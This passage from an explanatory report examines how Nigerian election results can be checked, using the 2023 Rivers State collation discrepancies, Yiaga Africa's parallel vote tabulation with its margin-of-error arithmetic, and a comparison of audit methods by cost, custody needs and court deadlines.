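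The difference was large enough to change which party won Rivers State. The commission declared 231,591 votes for Tinubu's party and 175,071 for Obi's, according to Olisah (2023), in *2023 presidential election*. With Premium Times' figures for Obio/Akpor, the totals would be about 168,500 and 244,600. The BBC found that the discrepancies in Rivers were not enough to change the national outcome. Legit.ng reported that the commission's spokesman said nobody should comment while the matter was in court.

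If the new electronic result sheet had existed in 2023, all 1,116 sheets could have passed its checks and a collation officer could still have announced 80,239. A comparison audit would have found the problem before anyone opened a ballot box, because it starts by adding up the subtotals and can't proceed unless the sum matches the declared total.

The posted sheets were imperfect evidence, though. Premium Times counted the figures as they appeared, and officials at some units had uploaded the sheet for the wrong election, according to Daybreak's *Results on INEC portal shows Peter Obi won Tinubu in Rivers State*. Trust Radio's *INEC’s Broken Promises* reports that officials for at least five polling sites in Obio/Akpor had crossed out hundreds of votes before uploading the sheets. On one sheet, someone had changed a number but not the words beside it, a mismatch that software could check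 for. TheCable's *INEC's broken promises* reports that more than 14,000 sheets across Nigeria were too blurry to read. An expert witness for Obi put the number of blurred sheets at 18,088, according to Leadership.

### Parallel vote tabulation

Adding up thousands of sheets by hand takes weeks, but observers can estimate a result much sooner from a random sample of polling units. In a parallel vote tabulation, or quick count, they watch the count at each sampled unit and send the figures to their own centre, without using the commission's software or collation. For the 2023 presidential election, Yiaga Africa sent 3,014 observers, in pairs, to 1,507 units and received reports from 1,454 of them.

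Every estimate has a margin of error because another random sample would give a slightly different answer. If the units are of similar size, the 95 per cent margin is roughly:

1.96 × s / √n

Here n is the number of polling units and s is the typical spread of a party's share between them. If s is 25 percentage points, 1,454 units give a margin of error of 1.3 points, but 50 units in a single state give 6.9. Halving the margin requires four times as many units. The number of units matters more than the number of voters because people at the same polling unit often vote alike.

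In Rivers, Yiaga's estimates had wide margins but were still informative. Realnews' *YIAGA Africa says figures it recorded during presidential election different from INEC's* (2023) gives the figures:

| Party | Yiaga's estimate | Declared share |
|---|---|---|
| APC (Tinubu) | 21.7% ± 5 | 44.2% |
| Labour Party (Obi) | 50.8% ± 10.6 | 33.4% |
| PDP (Atiku) | 22.2% ± 6 | 16.9% |

Atiku's declared share was within Yiaga's estimated range, but Tinubu's was more than 17 points above it. This supports the newspapers' findings well because Yiaga's figures came from its own observers, whereas the newspapers used sheets on the commission's portal.

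A quick count can confirm a winner and also reveal manipulation. In 2015 the Transition Monitoring Group (TMG), a Nigerian observer coalition, confirmed that Muhammadu Buhari had won the presidency. But in the South South region, TMG (2015) estimated turnout at 40.6 per cent, give or take 4.5 points, against an official 55.9 per cent. It concluded that someone had inflated turnout during collation.

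The method can't settle a race that is closer than its margin of error. It also depends on observers reaching the sampled units, and the places they can't reach may be the ones with the most fraud. Yiaga Africa couldn't verify the result of Imo State's governorship election in November 2023 because too much data was missing and there were too many serious incidents. Its *Results Verification Statement on the November 2023 Governorship Elections* (2023) asked the commission to audit the results itself.

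### False counts, lost paper, cost and deadlines

The methods detect different kinds of fraud, and none reliably catches all three in the table.

| Method | False figures on the original sheet | Total changed during collation | Stuffed ballot box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check with review of flags | Only if the figures look inconsistent or unusual | No, if the check is at the polling unit | Only if turnout looks wrong |
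| Random sheets compared with ballots | Likely, if many sheets are false | Only if auditors also check the totals | No |
| Risk-limiting audit | Likely, if the fraud changed the winner | Yes, when auditors add up the subtotals | No |
| Public posting of sheets | Only if someone has another record | Yes, if someone adds up the sheets | No |
| Parallel vote tabulation | Only if observers saw the true count | Yes, if the change exceeds the margin of error | Only if observers saw it |

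Even a full recount can't correct for ballot stuffing, because the false ballots are in the box with the real ones. Preventing it depends on accreditation records and on people watching the polling station. Witnesses are also the main protection against a false count. Yiaga Africa's *Post-Election Statement on the 2023 Presidential Election* (2023) reports that officials at 98 per cent of the polling units Yiaga observed showed party agents how every ballot was marked.

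The paper ballots also have to stay intact, because if someone can replace them between the count and the audit, the audit may confirm a false result. Lindeman and Stark warn that without convincing evidence that nobody altered, added or lost ballots, a risk-limiting audit "might be mere theater". Shein and Brown recommend checking seals and custody logs, and comparing the number of ballots with the number of voters. Nigeria would have to do this for boxes from every polling unit before drawing the sample, since nobody could know in advance which ones it would include.

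Counting the ballots can be cheap. One early California audit cost 35 cents per ballot, and at that price recounting the 120,000 ballots from 299 Nigerian polling units would cost about $42,000. Transport, storage and guards would probably cost much more. The total cost is also hard to predict, because a risk-limiting audit can turn into a full national recount.

An audit that can correct the outcome must finish before the result becomes final. Every county in Colorado completes one before certifying results, according to The Fulcrum's *A Democracy Cannot Run on an AI Model*, but American officials generally count votes with machines. Where votes are counted at polling stations, moving the ballots to a central place for an audit takes time, and Nigeria can declare a presidential result within days.

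A check used in court also has to meet the court's deadline. Kenya's Supreme Court has 14 days to decide a presidential petition, while Premium Times published its review of Nigeria's February 2023 election in April. Comparing 299 sheets with the published figures is much quicker. If two clerks each spent two minutes on every sheet, the comparison would take about 20 hours of work, or two hours for ten people, once they had the paper.
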